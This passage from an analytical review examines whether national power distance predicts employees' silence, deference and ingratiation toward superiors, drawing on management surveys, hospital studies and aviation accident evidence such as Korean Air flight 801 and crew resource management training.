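Managers score high on the index if they rely on rules and their boss, and low if they rely on their own experience and their subordinates. Across countries, the index correlated at 0.60 with Hofstede's power distance. Reliance on colleagues at the same level was unrelated to power distance, individualism or any of the seven other cultural measures the researchers tested.

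This is some of the better evidence that power distance concerns superiors in particular. The questions don't mention fear or disagreement, so the result is less circular than most findings about silence. But the researchers offered another explanation for the result on colleagues. Managers may see their colleagues as members of their own group in some countries and as outsiders in others. Collectivism would then increase reliance on colleagues in the first case and reduce it in the second, and the two effects could cancel out.

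The effects of rank and group loyalty are hard to separate here too, because individualism had a correlation of −0.54 with vertical guidance. The best combination of values the researchers found was power distance and "mastery" (the value a culture places on getting ahead through self-assertion), which together explained 46% of the differences between countries. The researchers considered only measures of values, so national wealth may account for some of these differences.

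Power distance often doesn't predict the scores of individual countries. Ugandan managers relied most on vertical guidance (32.0) and Finnish managers least (−40.7), roughly as expected, but Colombia and Austria had the same score (−17.0), even though Colombia's power distance is among the highest in the world and Austria's among the lowest. France combines high power distance with high individualism, and its managers relied less on vertical guidance (−8.0) than American managers did (5.2), the opposite of what power distance predicts. Individualism doesn't predict this result either, because the United States is more individualist than France.

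Reliance on a superior is also ambiguous. A manager may say that the boss affected a decision because the boss gave good advice, issued an order or had to sign the form. Unlike good advice, an order or a required signature can affect a decision without changing the manager's mind.

Smith and colleagues also found strong signs of response style. The average of all 64 ratings should have been about the same in every country, but it was higher in countries with more power distance (a correlation of 0.49), apparently because managers there tended to rate everything higher. The researchers subtracted this average before calculating their results. Without the correction, the correlation between power distance and reliance on each source would have been 0.33 higher on average, and managers in high power distance countries would have seemed readier to rely on almost anyone.

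The same habit might affect surveys of silence. If people in high power distance countries tend to choose higher numbers, all their silence scores will be a little too high. The low scores in China suggest any such effect is not overwhelming.

Smith, Peterson and Koopman's follow-up study of 7,380 middle managers in 60 countries, *Demographic effects on the use of vertical sources of guidance by managers* (2005), again found that Hofstede's scores predicted reliance on vertical guidance. Reliance also varied with the managers' age, sex and department, and with the type of ownership.

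### The boss's attitude to hierarchy

Bosses differ in how much disagreement they will accept, but most of these surveys treat silence as a trait of employees. Botero and Van Dyne found that people with lower power distance spoke up more in both the United States and Colombia. They also asked how good employees' relationships with their leaders were, which covered loyalty, liking and a sense of obligation, according to the Institute for Public Relations. In the American survey, power distance made more difference to speaking up when the relationship was good. Even Americans who got on well with their boss tended to hold back if they perceived high power distance.

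This suggests something other than fear was keeping them quiet, since people are presumably less afraid of a boss they like. In Colombia, the quality of the relationship didn't significantly change the effect of power distance. The institute's summary suggests this may be because Colombians communicate less explicitly, but both samples were small, so the result could equally be chance.

Guzman and Fu, in *Leader–subordinate congruence in power distance values and voice behaviour*, measured the power distance values of 236 subordinates and their leaders. They noted that earlier studies of subordinates' values alone had given mixed results. Subordinates spoke up most when their leader had low power distance values, whether their own were low or high. Emotional trust in the leader accounted for the relation between the pair's values and speaking up.

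If this holds more widely, employees in high power distance countries may be quiet partly because of who their bosses are. Someone who moved from a strict manager to an egalitarian one might start to object without changing their own beliefs. The finding fits with the survey by Huang and colleagues, in which an encouraging climate went with less silence regardless of the country's power distance.

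A cultural difference between boss and subordinate can itself discourage speaking up. In *Speaking Out and Speaking Up in Multicultural Settings*, Ng, Van Dyne and Ang (2019) studied project teams and supervisor-subordinate pairs in a global organization. Subordinates spoke up less when the values of their home country differed more from those of their supervisor's. In the project teams, cultural distance from teammates made no such difference overall.

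Employees seem to have spoken up less to culturally distant supervisors because they were less confident that it would achieve anything, especially those who lacked the skills to deal with other cultures. This resembles the resigned silence that Knoll and colleagues measured, but it arises from the cultural difference between employee and supervisor, whichever country has the steeper hierarchy. A Danish manager in Malaysia may therefore hear few objections for reasons that have little to do with how Malaysians treat Malaysian bosses.

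### Doctors, nurses and other forms of rank

Hospitals have steep hierarchies almost everywhere, and silence in them can harm patients. This makes them a good place to study whether national culture adds to the effect of professional rank. In *A cross-cultural survey of residents’ perceived barriers in questioning/challenging authority* (2006), Kobayashi and colleagues asked 175 American and 65 Japanese residents, who are doctors in specialist training, what affected their willingness to question or challenge their seniors.

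Comparing people in the same job helps, since residents in both countries depend on senior doctors for their training. But senior doctors also know more than residents, so some reluctance to challenge them is sensible. The survey asked residents what influences them but didn't observe them on a ward, and 65 people give only a rough picture of Japanese doctors.

Low power distance does not guarantee that junior doctors will speak up. Martinez (2017) sent an anonymous questionnaire to 1,800 interns and residents at six American teaching hospitals in 2013 and 2014, and 47% responded. The American Medical Association's *To err is human. To speak up?* reports that only 9% said they would be willing to raise a breach of professionalism with an attending, the senior doctor in charge. The residents were more willing to speak up about an ordinary threat to patient safety. Martinez thought this was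 because criticizing unprofessional behaviour can seem like an attack on someone's character, and so feels more confrontational.

This is a very high level of silence for a country whose employees supposedly feel free to contradict their bosses. It also shows how much people's willingness to speak up depends on the subject of the disagreement. A survey that asked Japanese doctors about drug doses and American doctors about rude colleagues could easily make the Americans look more deferential.

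*Assertiveness in Nursing*, a systematic review, includes a study in which Omura and colleagues interviewed 23 nurses in Japan. The nurses described hierarchy, age-based seniority and fear of offending colleagues as obstacles to speaking up. In another study, 15 nurses from four Korean hospitals named hierarchy, seniority and heavy workloads as obstacles, and said that supportive managers and good role models encouraged them to speak up. Fear of offending colleagues is closer to concern for harmony than to respect for rank, so the Japanese interviews give some support to both explanations.

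Sex can also affect a person's rank. In *Seen but not heard*, Adisa, Ogbonnaya and colleagues (2024) studied women in Nigerian workplaces through 52 interviews and about 200 hours of observation. They concluded that acceptance of hierarchy combines with male dominance to make it hard for women to voice opinions or complaints, and that religious teachings can reinforce the expectation that women keep quiet. These women may defer to male colleagues with the same job title, which a survey about "bosses" would miss.

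The interviews were only with women in Nigeria, so they can't show how much more silent these women are than men there or women elsewhere. In the survey by Knoll and colleagues, women reported very slightly more resigned and fearful silence than men on average. But that survey didn't include Nigeria, and the difference could easily be large in a few of its 33 countries even though the average difference is small.

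## Surveys of ingratiation and other ways of influencing a boss

Some employees only withhold their objections, while others praise a bad plan, or compliment the boss and volunteer for dull jobs in the hope of being liked. Power distance could make such ingratiation more or less common. In a steep hierarchy, the boss may have more control over people's careers, which makes the boss's favour more valuable. But if rank depends on family, age or length of service, flattering the boss may gain people little.

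Large international surveys on this subject are rare. A research group led by the American management scholar David Ralston has carried out several, using successive versions of one questionnaire.

### What managers in 41 societies thought acceptable

Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2009), in *Ethical preferences for influencing superiors*, surveyed 9,990 managers and professionals by post between 2002 and 2004. The response rate averaged 23% across societies. Respondents used an eight-point scale to rate how acceptable their co-workers would find each of 38 ways of trying to influence a superior.

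Ralston and colleagues asked about co-workers because people tend to describe themselves favorably. The scores measure what people believe their colleagues would find acceptable, which may differ from what they or their colleagues do. For example, a manager who never flatters the boss might still report that everyone else finds flattery acceptable.

The researchers grouped 17 of the tactics into three classes. To correct for response style, they converted each person's ratings into standard deviations above or below that person's own average.

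| Class | Examples | Average score | Range across societies | Share of variation between societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizationally beneficial | Showing that one can get the job done, working overtime | 0.92 | 0.60 to 1.10 | 8.5% |
| Self-indulgent | Blaming others for mistakes, taking credit for their work | −0.60 | −0.85 to −0.25 | 12.7% |
| Destructive | Industrial espionage, offering a superior sexual favours | −0.97 | −1.15 to −0.36 | 7.2% |

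Respondents in all 41 societies put the three classes in this order. This isn't very surprising, since few people anywhere are likely to consider espionage more acceptable than working overtime. Answers varied much less between societies than between people in the same society. South Africa's score for destructive tactics (−0.36) was far higher than any other, but a larger South African sample in a later survey gave typical answers, so the high score probably reflects who happened to reply.

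None of the three classes measures agreement with the boss. Working overtime or providing sexual favours may please a boss, but neither requires an employee to endorse the boss's opinions. The study can't show where employees flatter their bosses most, though its size often makes it relevant to discussions of ingratiation.

### Wealth and individualism as predictors

Ralston and colleagues then tested what predicted the scores. They had considered five cultural measures, but kept only individualism, which earlier researchers had found the most reliable. Power distance does not appear in their models. The main results, in the same units as the scores above, were:

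| Difference | Beneficial | Self-indulgent | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more national income per person | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| 60 points more individualism in the country | Not significant | Not significant | −0.08 |
| One point more individualism in the person | −0.036 | +0.019 | Not significant |

A country's rate of economic growth and level of democracy made no significant difference. People in more senior jobs viewed beneficial tactics slightly more favourably, and women viewed destructive ones slightly less favourably.

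Wealth and individualism had a correlation of 0.57 across the 41 societies, so their effects are hard to separate. When Ralston and colleagues put both in one model, the signs of some coefficients changed, so they tested them in separate models. The apparent effect of individualism on destructive tactics may therefore be an effect of wealth. They suggested that people in poorer countries are under more pressure to get results by whatever means they can.

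### Getting the boss to like you

Later versions of the questionnaire include a class of tactics that is closer to ingratiation. In *Societal-Level Versus Individual-Level Predictions of Ethical Behavior*, Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2013) surveyed 16,229 business professionals in 48 societies with one of these versions. They called these tactics "image management", which they summed up as trying to get others to like oneself. The five items include volunteering for undesirable tasks to win the superior's appreciation and behaving in ways meant to win others' admiration. The examples they give do not include agreeing with the boss's opinions, so this is still not a measure of opinion conformity.

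On a scale from 1 (extremely unacceptable) to 8 (extremely acceptable), image management averaged 4.71, close to the midpoint. Tactics that help the organization averaged 6.25, self-serving ones 2.42 and malicious ones 1.67. The order was the same in every society except Algeria, where image management scored higher (4.99) than helping the organization (4.41). Only 100 Algerians took part, and their average for helping the organization was more than a point below any other society's, so this exception may not mean much.

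Ralston and colleagues again tested individualism and collectivism but not power distance. Their averages for image management can be set beside Hofstede's scores:

| Society | Power distance index | Acceptability of image management |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 58 | 5.61 |
| Israel | 13 | 5.23 |
| United States | 40 | 5.21 |
| Malaysia | 104 | 5.00 |
| China | 80 | 4.88 |
| Austria | 11 | 4.68 |
| India | 77 | 4.20 |
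| France | 68 | 4.18 |
| Slovakia | 104 | 4.18 |
| Greece | 60 | 3.87 |

Across the 44 societies with both figures, the correlation is about −0.3, so people in countries with more power distance tend to find image management slightly less acceptable. In a straight-line fit to the averages, acceptability falls by about 0.35 points for every 60 points of power distance. Acceptability also fell by 0.019 points for each year of a respondent's age, so a 60-point difference in power distance corresponds to about the same drop as an 18-year difference in age.

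The correlation is barely statistically significant, and it depends heavily on two countries, Israel and Slovakia. Without them it shrinks to about −0.2, which could easily be chance. Richer societies also rated image management as more acceptable, so wealth could account for part of the correlation.

Comparing France with Costa Rica best separates acceptance of rank from group loyalty, and the results support neither as an explanation for tolerance of ingratiation. French respondents, whose country is high in both power distance and individualism, rated the acceptability of image management at 4.18. Costa Ricans, whose country is low in both, rated it at 4.45. If acceptance of rank made people more tolerant of ingratiation, the French should have scored higher. Group loyalty would predict the gap only if it encouraged ingratiation, but individuals with more collectivist values rated image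 management as less acceptable (a coefficient of −0.125), and those with more individualist values rated it as more acceptable (0.163). These effects are small. Someone one standard deviation higher on individualism would rate image management about 0.08 points higher.

Hofstede's individualism scores did not predict the acceptability of image management, but GLOBE's scores for institutional collectivism did. The coefficient was −0.43, so a society one standard deviation higher in institutional collectivism would rate image management about 0.2 points less acceptable. Knoll and colleagues had found less resigned silence where institutional collectivism was higher, but they used GLOBE's practice scores, while Ralston and colleagues used its value scores, so the two results may not concern the same thing. If they do, they might suggest that employees in societies with more institutional collectivism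 deal with their bosses more openly.

### Whether the averages are comparable

Comparing countries on this questionnaire is also risky because, as in the survey of silence by Knoll and colleagues, people with the same attitude may answer differently in different countries. Ralston, Terpstra-Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a global-business-subculture effect on gender differences?*, tested for this with data collected from 9,058 business professionals in 40 societies between 2001 and 2011. The image management items correlated with one another in roughly similar ways across societies, but the researchers couldn't establish the stricter equivalence needed to compare averages. They adjusted for response style and concentrated on relations between variables instead.

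They found no significant difference between men and women in how acceptable image management seemed. About 11% of the variation in its ratings was between societies, the same share as in the 2013 survey. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the group reuses much of its data. For example, the 2009 and 2013 surveys both include 329 Malaysians and 280 Thais with the same average ages.

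Ralston and colleagues also argued that businesspeople around the world increasingly share a set of norms, whatever the rest of their society believes. If so, all these surveys will underestimate how much countries differ. For example, export managers in Malaysia and Germany may have learned much the same office manners, while schoolteachers in the two countries have not.

A country's norms can also change within a working life. Danis, Liu and Vacek (2011), in *Values and Upward Influence Strategies in Transition*, surveyed 416 Czech managers, professionals and business students. The generation from before the country's political and economic transition viewed tactics that benefit the individual more favourably than the later generation did. The national power distance score can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both generations.

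### Older comparisons of countries and regions

In an earlier study, *Strategies of Upward Influence*, Ralston, Gustafson and colleagues (1993) asked American and Hong Kong Chinese managers how likely they were to use various tactics themselves, and how risky and how ethical each one seemed. The Americans were more likely to use image management, which the researchers interpreted as a way of standing out from rivals in the firm. The Hong Kong managers were more likely to use informal networks to get information. In *Ethical Perceptions of Organizational Politics*, Ralston, Giacalone and Terpstra (1994) found that managers from the two places also differed in how ethical they thought various tactics were.

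Hong Kong scores 68 on power distance and the United States 40, so this fits the idea that people ingratiate less where power distance is higher. But Hong Kong is also far less individualist, and standing out from rivals is an individualist aim. In the 2013 survey, Americans rated image management only about 0.15 standard deviations more acceptable (5.21) than people in Hong Kong did (5.06). Either the two places have become more alike, or people in Hong Kong use image management less even though they find it nearly as acceptable.

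Studies of more countries have not settled whether rank or individualism matters. *Strategies of Upward Influence* (Ralston, Vollmer and colleagues, 2001) compared Germany, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, India, Mexico and the United States. It found that "soft" tactics based on relationships were more acceptable in individualist cultures, but concluded that existing research on values only partly explained the overall pattern. *Vietnam* (Ralston, Terpstra-Tong and colleagues, 2006) described Vietnam as largely unique in a comparison with China, France and the United States. Vietnam, China and France all have high power distance, but in the 2013 figures for image management, Vietnam (4.95) is close to China (4.88) and well above France (4.18).

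The group's most direct discussion of power distance is in a conference paper, *How Do You Climb the Corporate Ladder?* by Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2005). They cited six earlier studies that linked higher power distance to more assertive and coercive tactics and to less ingratiation and impression management. Ralston was an author of four of them. They surveyed 8,154 managers and professionals in 35 societies, grouped most of the societies into seven regions, and used power distance and other cultural measures to predict how the regions would rank.

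Power distance didn't predict the regional pattern for tactics that help the organization or for self-indulgent ones. The researchers thought it might help to predict acceptance of destructive tactics, but East Asian respondents found these as unacceptable as respondents in English-speaking countries did. A measure from Trompenaars's data on how people gain status best matched the ratings of tactics that help the organization. The same measure had also predicted conformity in the line-judging experiments.

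This is only a rough test, because Ralston and colleagues compared whole regions without including power distance in the analysis, and seven regions are too few to tell several cultural measures apart. They also left out image management, so they couldn't check the claim about ingratiation they had taken from earlier studies.

### Does power distance bring more flattery or less?

The available data weakly suggest that people use ingratiation less where power distance is high. The six earlier studies, the comparison of Hong Kong with the United States and the weak correlation in the 2013 figures all support this, but they mostly come from the same researchers and rely on questionnaires.

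The surveys also don't show that people flatter less because their status is fixed. Testing that explanation would require comparing how much people gain from flattery in steeper and flatter hierarchies. In *Can Upward Influence Strategies Win the Delegation from Supervisors?*, Cheng (2016) examined whether influence tactics lead supervisors in Taiwan to delegate more, and whether this depends on power distance orientation. But a study in one country can't show whether the rewards of flattery differ between countries. Individualism offers a simpler explanation for the pattern, since individualists seem more comfortable promoting themselves to anyone, including a boss.

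Acceptability ratings also don't reliably show how often people use a tactic. People who see a lot of flattery at work may dislike it more as a result. Similarly, GLOBE's managers wanted less inequality of power in societies where they saw more of it. If Greeks rate image management as less acceptable than Americans do, Greek employees may rarely do it, or they may be tired of colleagues who do. The second explanation would fit the idea that people flatter more where rank matters more.

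Power distance might even have opposite effects on different kinds of ingratiation. In a strict hierarchy, a junior engineer who compliments the director or tries to get noticed may seem presumptuous, while agreeing with the director is safe. Such a society could have little image management and a great deal of opinion conformity. The large surveys would miss this because they don't measure agreement separately. Even a survey that did might miss some of it, since an engineer who sees agreement as good manners may not regard it as a tactic.

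## Aviation: pilots' attitudes and accident records

An airliner has a captain, who is in command, and a first officer, a qualified pilot of lower rank. Many older aircraft also had a flight engineer. While one pilot flies, the other handles the radio, watches the instruments and must point out mistakes, so a first officer is one of the few employees whose job includes correcting a superior. A recorder captures what the crew say, and investigators often publish a transcript after a crash. The stakes are also much higher than in a laboratory, since a first officer who keeps quiet about a serious error may die along with everyone else on board.

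Rank is as hard to separate from experience in a cockpit as in other workplaces, because captains have usually flown more than first officers. Most crashes also have several causes, and someone's failure to speak up may be only one of them.

### What pilots think about questioning a captain

In the 1990s, psychologists at the University of Texas surveyed pilots around the world. One of them, Ashleigh Merritt, used answers from 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries to test whether Hofstede's country differences also appear among pilots. Merritt reported in 2000 that they do, but less clearly with Hofstede's own questions and formulas than when the questions were allowed to differ from his. Wu, Liu and Kelly (2020) report in *Aviation Education Impacts on Cockpit Culture of Chinese Student Pilots* that Merritt's scores correlated at 0.87 with Hofstede's power distance index and at 0.96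 with his individualism scores.

These correlations are high for surveys taken about twenty years apart in different industries. Pilots are also a well-matched sample, because they do nearly the same job everywhere. But some of the agreement may come from the choice of questions, because a researcher who can choose among many will find some that fit by chance, especially with only 19 countries.

Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, ranked pilots from 22 places on a "Command Scale". It measures how far pilots accept autocratic leaders and think that juniors should not question a superior's decisions. Some of the rankings are:

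| Rank (1 = least accepting) | Pilots from | Hofstede's power distance index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ireland | 28 |
| 2 | Denmark | 18 |
| 6 | United States | 40 |
| 14 | Japan | 54 |
| 15 | Malaysia | 104 |
| 17 | South Korea | 60 |
| 20 | Taiwan | 58 |
| 21 | Philippines | 94 |
| 22 | Morocco | 70 |

Across the 20 countries with scores on both measures, the rankings correlate at about 0.86. Merritt belonged to the same research group, and the two surveys probably share many pilots, so this does not independently confirm her result. No country averaged above about 50 on a 0–100 scale, which suggests that few pilots anywhere want a captain nobody may question.

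The results are good evidence that pilots' attitudes to rank differ between countries in roughly the way Hofstede's scores predict. They can't show that pilots with deferential attitudes speak up less, because a first officer may agree on a questionnaire that juniors shouldn't question captains and still warn the captain about a mountain ahead.

Pilots from high power distance countries were also more positive about automation and more likely to use it in all circumstances. Helmreich and colleagues suggested that pilots in some cultures may treat the computer as a high-status crew member whom they shouldn't question, but the survey didn't test this explanation. Airlines differ in how much automation their aircraft have and in when they require pilots to use it, which could produce the same pattern.

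A survey of aircrew in NATO's E-3A radar aircraft unit gives less support to the cultural scores. *Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* compared the aircrew's views on matters such as teamwork and criticism. Answers differed by nationality on three of five questions, but the differences didn't follow any pattern in the cultural scores. People in such a unit train and fly together, which may have made their attitudes more alike.

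### Korean Air flight 801

Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. Writers often blame the crash on deference. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), includes a detailed record of what the crew said.

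Pilots who can't see the runway usually follow the glideslope, a radio signal that marks the correct descent path. Guam's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. They had to stay above 2,000 feet until they reached a marker, above 1,440 feet until they passed a radio beacon on the hill, and above 560 feet until they could see the runway. The captain, who was flying on autopilot, twice asked for the next lower altitude too soon.

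| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 151 | The flight engineer asks whether the glideslope is working, and the captain says it is |
| 146 | The first officer says it is not usable |
| 109 | The captain asks for 1,440 feet too early |
| 53 | The captain asks for 560 feet too early, and the first officer sets it |
| 12 | An automatic voice announces the minimum height, and nobody responds |
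| 8 | The first officer dismisses an automatic warning that the aircraft is descending too fast |
| 6 | The first officer calls for a missed approach, which means abandoning the landing |
| 4 | The captain starts to abandon the landing |

The first officer contradicted the captain about the glideslope within seconds and later called for a missed approach in plain words. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the captain had pulled up at the automatic announcement, and might have cleared it if he had reacted strongly to the first officer's call.

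The first officer did not object to either of the early descents, although company rules required him to. The NTSB considered three explanations. The captain's briefing may have left the others unprepared to check him, they may have shared his mistake about where they were, or they may have seen the mistake and been unwilling to confront him. The investigators could not tell which was right. The first officer dismissed an automated warning about the rate of descent, which seems to favour a shared mistake. If he had known that the aircraft was dangerously low but been unwilling to confront the captain, he would have had little reason to dismiss the warning.

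Other evidence suggests that he may not have known. Investigators found an out-of-date chart in the cockpit, with different altitudes for the steps, and he may have been using it. Korean Air had trained the crew only on approaches where the beacon that measures distance is at the airport. Guam's was 3.3 nautical miles short of the airport, so a crew who expected the usual arrangement would have thought they were nearly at the airport.

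The captain had been awake for 11 hours, it was after midnight in Seoul, and about 20 minutes before the crash he said he was sleepy. A warning system on the ground could have alerted air traffic controllers 64 seconds before impact, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had disabled it around Guam because of false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and flying, together with the other two men's failure to monitor him. It listed his fatigue, the airline's training and the disabled warning system as contributing factors. The NTSB did not mention national culture in this statement, though an unwillingness to confront the captain could be part of the failure to monitor him.

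### Gladwell's argument and its critics

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made Korean Air a main example in his book *Outliers* (2008). *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) summarizes his argument. Airliners are designed to be flown by two people who check each other, and crashes usually involve failures of teamwork and communication. In many of the cases Gladwell examined, the crew came from a high power distance country, and the first officer used hints and polite requests in place of plain statements, which linguists call "mitigated speech". A busy or exhausted captain can easily miss a hint that may be enough in an office.

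Eighteen minutes before the Guam crash, the first officer asked whether it was raining more in the area. The captain had just proposed steering around the weather, and he then told the first officer to request a detour of ten miles, which the controller approved. Gladwell took the question as a veiled warning about the landing, but the recording fits the simpler interpretation that the first officer was asking about the weather they planned to avoid. Even if the question was a hint, the captain seems to have understood it.

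The evidence for deference is stronger in the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. A captain training on an aircraft type new to him was flying under an instructor's supervision. According to the accident report, as quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, his "deference to authority likely played some role" in his not abandoning the landing. Here the pilot at the controls may have deferred to the one monitoring him, the reverse of the situation on Guam.

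Enomoto and Geisler cite Hutchins, Holder and Perez, who criticized cultural explanations in 2002, before Gladwell's book appeared. They argued that accidents depend on a country's whole aviation infrastructure, including its regulators, airports, weather forecasts, maintenance and even the postal services that deliver new charts to pilots. Such details could matter, since there was an old chart in the Guam cockpit. If poorer countries have both weaker infrastructure and higher power distance, their crashes will seem to support a cultural explanation even if every first officer speaks freely.

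Merritt and Maurino (2004), in *Cross-Cultural Factors in Aviation Safety*, attributed cultural risk to encounters between people of one culture and people or equipment from another. The United States and Western Europe are the largest makers and buyers of aircraft, so pilots elsewhere do most of the adapting. On this view, even if a Korean crew and an American crew had the same attitude to rank, the Korean crew might have more trouble because American companies designed the cockpit and procedures with American crews in mind.

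### Comparing accidents between countries

Early comparisons seemed to support a link between power distance and crashes. A 1993 Boeing study found higher accident rates in countries with high power distance and lower rates in individualist ones. Soeters and Boer (2000) found the same pattern in the air forces of 14 NATO countries. Enomoto and Geisler pointed out that these studies had not accounted for differences in wealth or weather, and tried to do so with data from 68 countries from 1970 to 2012.

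They used regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their model predicted each country's number of accidents from its number of flights, its income per person, its winter weather and its power distance:

| Factor | Estimated change in accidents, 1970 to 2012 |
|---|---|
| One million more flights | +5 |
| $10,000 more income per person | −6 |
| 60 points more power distance | +30 |
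| 60 points more individualism, tested in place of power distance | −32 |
| Winter weather | Not significant |

Enomoto and Geisler concluded that culture matters even after these adjustments. Their result does not distinguish acceptance of rank from group loyalty, because they tested the two dimensions in separate models, which fit the data almost equally well. The result for individualism is also hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Helmreich and colleagues that collectivists might find teamwork and communication easier, which should lead to fewer accidents in collectivist countries.

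A more basic problem is that the model predicts the number of accidents instead of the rate per flight. Under the model, 60 extra points of power distance would add 30 accidents to any country's total. This would increase the United States' total of 1,335 accidents by about 2%, but more than double Costa Rica's total of 22. If reluctance to speak up makes each flight a little more dangerous, the number of extra accidents should depend on how many flights there are.

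The adjustments are also weak. Enomoto and Geisler had too little data on airports, maintenance and education, so they used income per person as a proxy for all three. But in their data, income correlated only weakly with education (0.19), investment in airports (0.14) and spending on airport maintenance (0.05). They had no separate measure of regulation. They measured weather by the amount of precipitation in freezing months, which is zero for most tropical countries, even those with frequent thunderstorms.

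Because Enomoto and Geisler published their data, the accident rates are easy to compare in a simpler way. The table below gives the median number of accidents per million flights, with the number of countries in brackets:

| Income per person | Power distance below 50 | Power distance 50 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 15.1 (2) | 17.7 (19) |
| $10,000 to $30,000 | 4.3 (5) | 11.5 (21) |
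| Over $30,000 | 4.0 (12) | 2.8 (9) |

Among the richest countries, those with higher power distance had slightly fewer accidents per flight. In the middle group, those with higher power distance had more accidents, but they were also poorer, by about $4,000 per person on average. Almost no poor countries have low power distance, so the data can't show whether low power distance would make flying safer there. In this table, wealth is more clearly related to safety than power distance is.

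These rates are also rough. Enomoto and Geisler's accident counts include corporate jets and military transports, but their flight counts include only airline departures. They describe the accidents as those "in a country", but count flights by that country's airlines wherever they take off. A Korean plane's crash on Guam may therefore be left out of South Korea's rate of 2.6 accidents per million flights, which is below the American rate of 4.5.

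Li, Harris and Chen's *Eastern minds in western cockpits* (2007) compared the causes of accidents instead of their frequency, so differences in the number of flights should matter less. It combined earlier analyses of accidents in Taiwan, India and the United States, which had all sorted human errors into the same 18 categories.

Seven categories differed significantly between the three places. Most concerned management, such as supervision, resources and the organization's climate, although decision errors also differed. The category for poor coordination within the crew did not differ significantly. If deference in the cockpit were the main way culture causes crashes, that category should have been among the most likely to differ.

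Li and colleagues concluded that national culture affects safety mostly through how organizations are managed. Their evidence points to management, but wealth and regulation could affect supervision and resources as easily as culture could. Investigators in the three places may also look for different things. An agency that routinely examines an airline's management will find more management faults than one that concentrates on the pilots.

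### Training crews to speak up

Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to share information, question decisions and catch one another's mistakes. It began in the United States, where power distance is fairly low. Helmreich and colleagues trace it to NASA research that found pilot error played a part in most crashes. One of the best-known examples was United Airlines flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978 after the crew failed to act on the danger.

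American first officers had trouble challenging captains too. The NTSB studied 37 major accidents involving American airlines between 1978 and 1990 and found that the captain was flying in more than 80% of them, while the first officer was supposed to be monitoring. Pilots often take turns flying, so the figure might be nearer half if rank made no difference. Captains may choose to fly the harder landings, which would explain some of the gap. But the NTSB also found that first officers had often failed to challenge captains' errors, and suggested that they may worry that questioning a decision will seem like questioning the captain's authority.

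The first courses, in the early 1980s, were only loosely connected to the errors they were supposed to prevent, and many participants lost sight of the courses' purpose. Later courses concentrated on spotting risks and catching errors before they do harm. Airlines also began to require some of the communication in their procedures. This probably makes speaking up easier, because a first officer who makes a required call is following the rules rather than criticizing the captain.

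Airlines can also change who has to correct whom, which doesn't require anyone to become less deferential. In a "monitored approach", the first officer flies most of the way down while the captain watches and offers corrections. The NTSB thought captains would be more comfortable correcting first officers than the reverse, and after the Guam crash it recommended research into how widely airlines could safely use this method.

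Helmreich and colleagues complained that trainers had applied the American courses "mindlessly" to pilots from other cultures, and that this had made the courses less effective. Telling a first officer to be assertive may work well where people already approve of assertiveness, but elsewhere a course might do better to present a warning as a service to the captain.

After one of its cargo aircraft crashed near London in December 1999, Korean Air went more than twenty years without another fatal accident. Gladwell gave much of the credit to a new manager from an American airline who had crews speak English, which lacks Korean's elaborate forms of address for superiors. The airline also made other changes, such as adding approaches like the one at Guam to its simulator training. The improvement suggests that an airline can have a good safety record whatever its country's power distance. But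 with so many changes, it can't show that franker first officers were the reason, although it is sometimes taken as proof that training can overcome culture.

Wu and colleagues surveyed student pilots at two Chinese universities with Merritt's questionnaire to measure whether training changes attitudes. They analysed 792 responses (726 according to their abstract). Power distance was highest among first-year students and lowest among those in their fourth and final year. Students begin flying in their third year, and Wu and colleagues attributed the fall to the students' training.

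The fall may be less dramatic than Wu and colleagues described, because year of study accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the pattern of students' scores on the four cultural dimensions. The researchers also surveyed different students in each year instead of following the same ones, so the older students may have been less accepting of hierarchy when they arrived. The students' textbooks and lectures had taught them that low power distance makes flying safer, so they knew which answers were right, whether or not they would contradict a captain.

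### What crews do in flight

The most direct evidence about behaviour comes from cockpit recordings. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. Research assistants went through 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers, marked each turn in which someone raised a danger or expressed concern, and recorded whether the others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

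Someone spoke up in all but two of the accidents, so complete silence is rare even among crews that crash. On average, crew members raised a danger in about 14% of their turns. Among flights where anyone spoke up, the share ranged from 1% on Asiana 214 to 67% on PSA 182, an American flight. These extremes fit the cultural explanation, but PSA 182 collided with another aircraft, a very different emergency from Asiana 214's landing, which went wrong slowly.

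Noort and colleagues concluded that power distance explained some of the variation in speaking up, and described this as the first direct evidence of such a link during accidents. They used the power distance score of the country where the airline was registered, because they couldn't establish each pilot's nationality. Their measure counts any mention of a danger, such as a remark about birds near the runway, even if the first officer never challenges a captain's decision.

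Crews listened less to junior members than to captains, and junior members spoke up less on flights where people ignored or dismissed concerns. This relation was weak, explaining less than 5% of the variation. Similarly, employees in the workplace surveys were less silent where managers seemed willing to listen.

Crews spoke up less, on average, in accidents after 1981, when CRM was starting to spread, than in earlier ones. The training may still have worked. If it helps crews prevent crashes, a collection of accidents will leave out the flights where speaking up worked, and a larger share of the crews in it will have spoken up too little. Later transcripts may also be longer and contain more routine talk. Listening improved over the same period. Noort and colleagues concluded that the training had improved speaking up, but only in countries with lower power distance, which supports the complaint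 that the American courses did not work as well in other countries.

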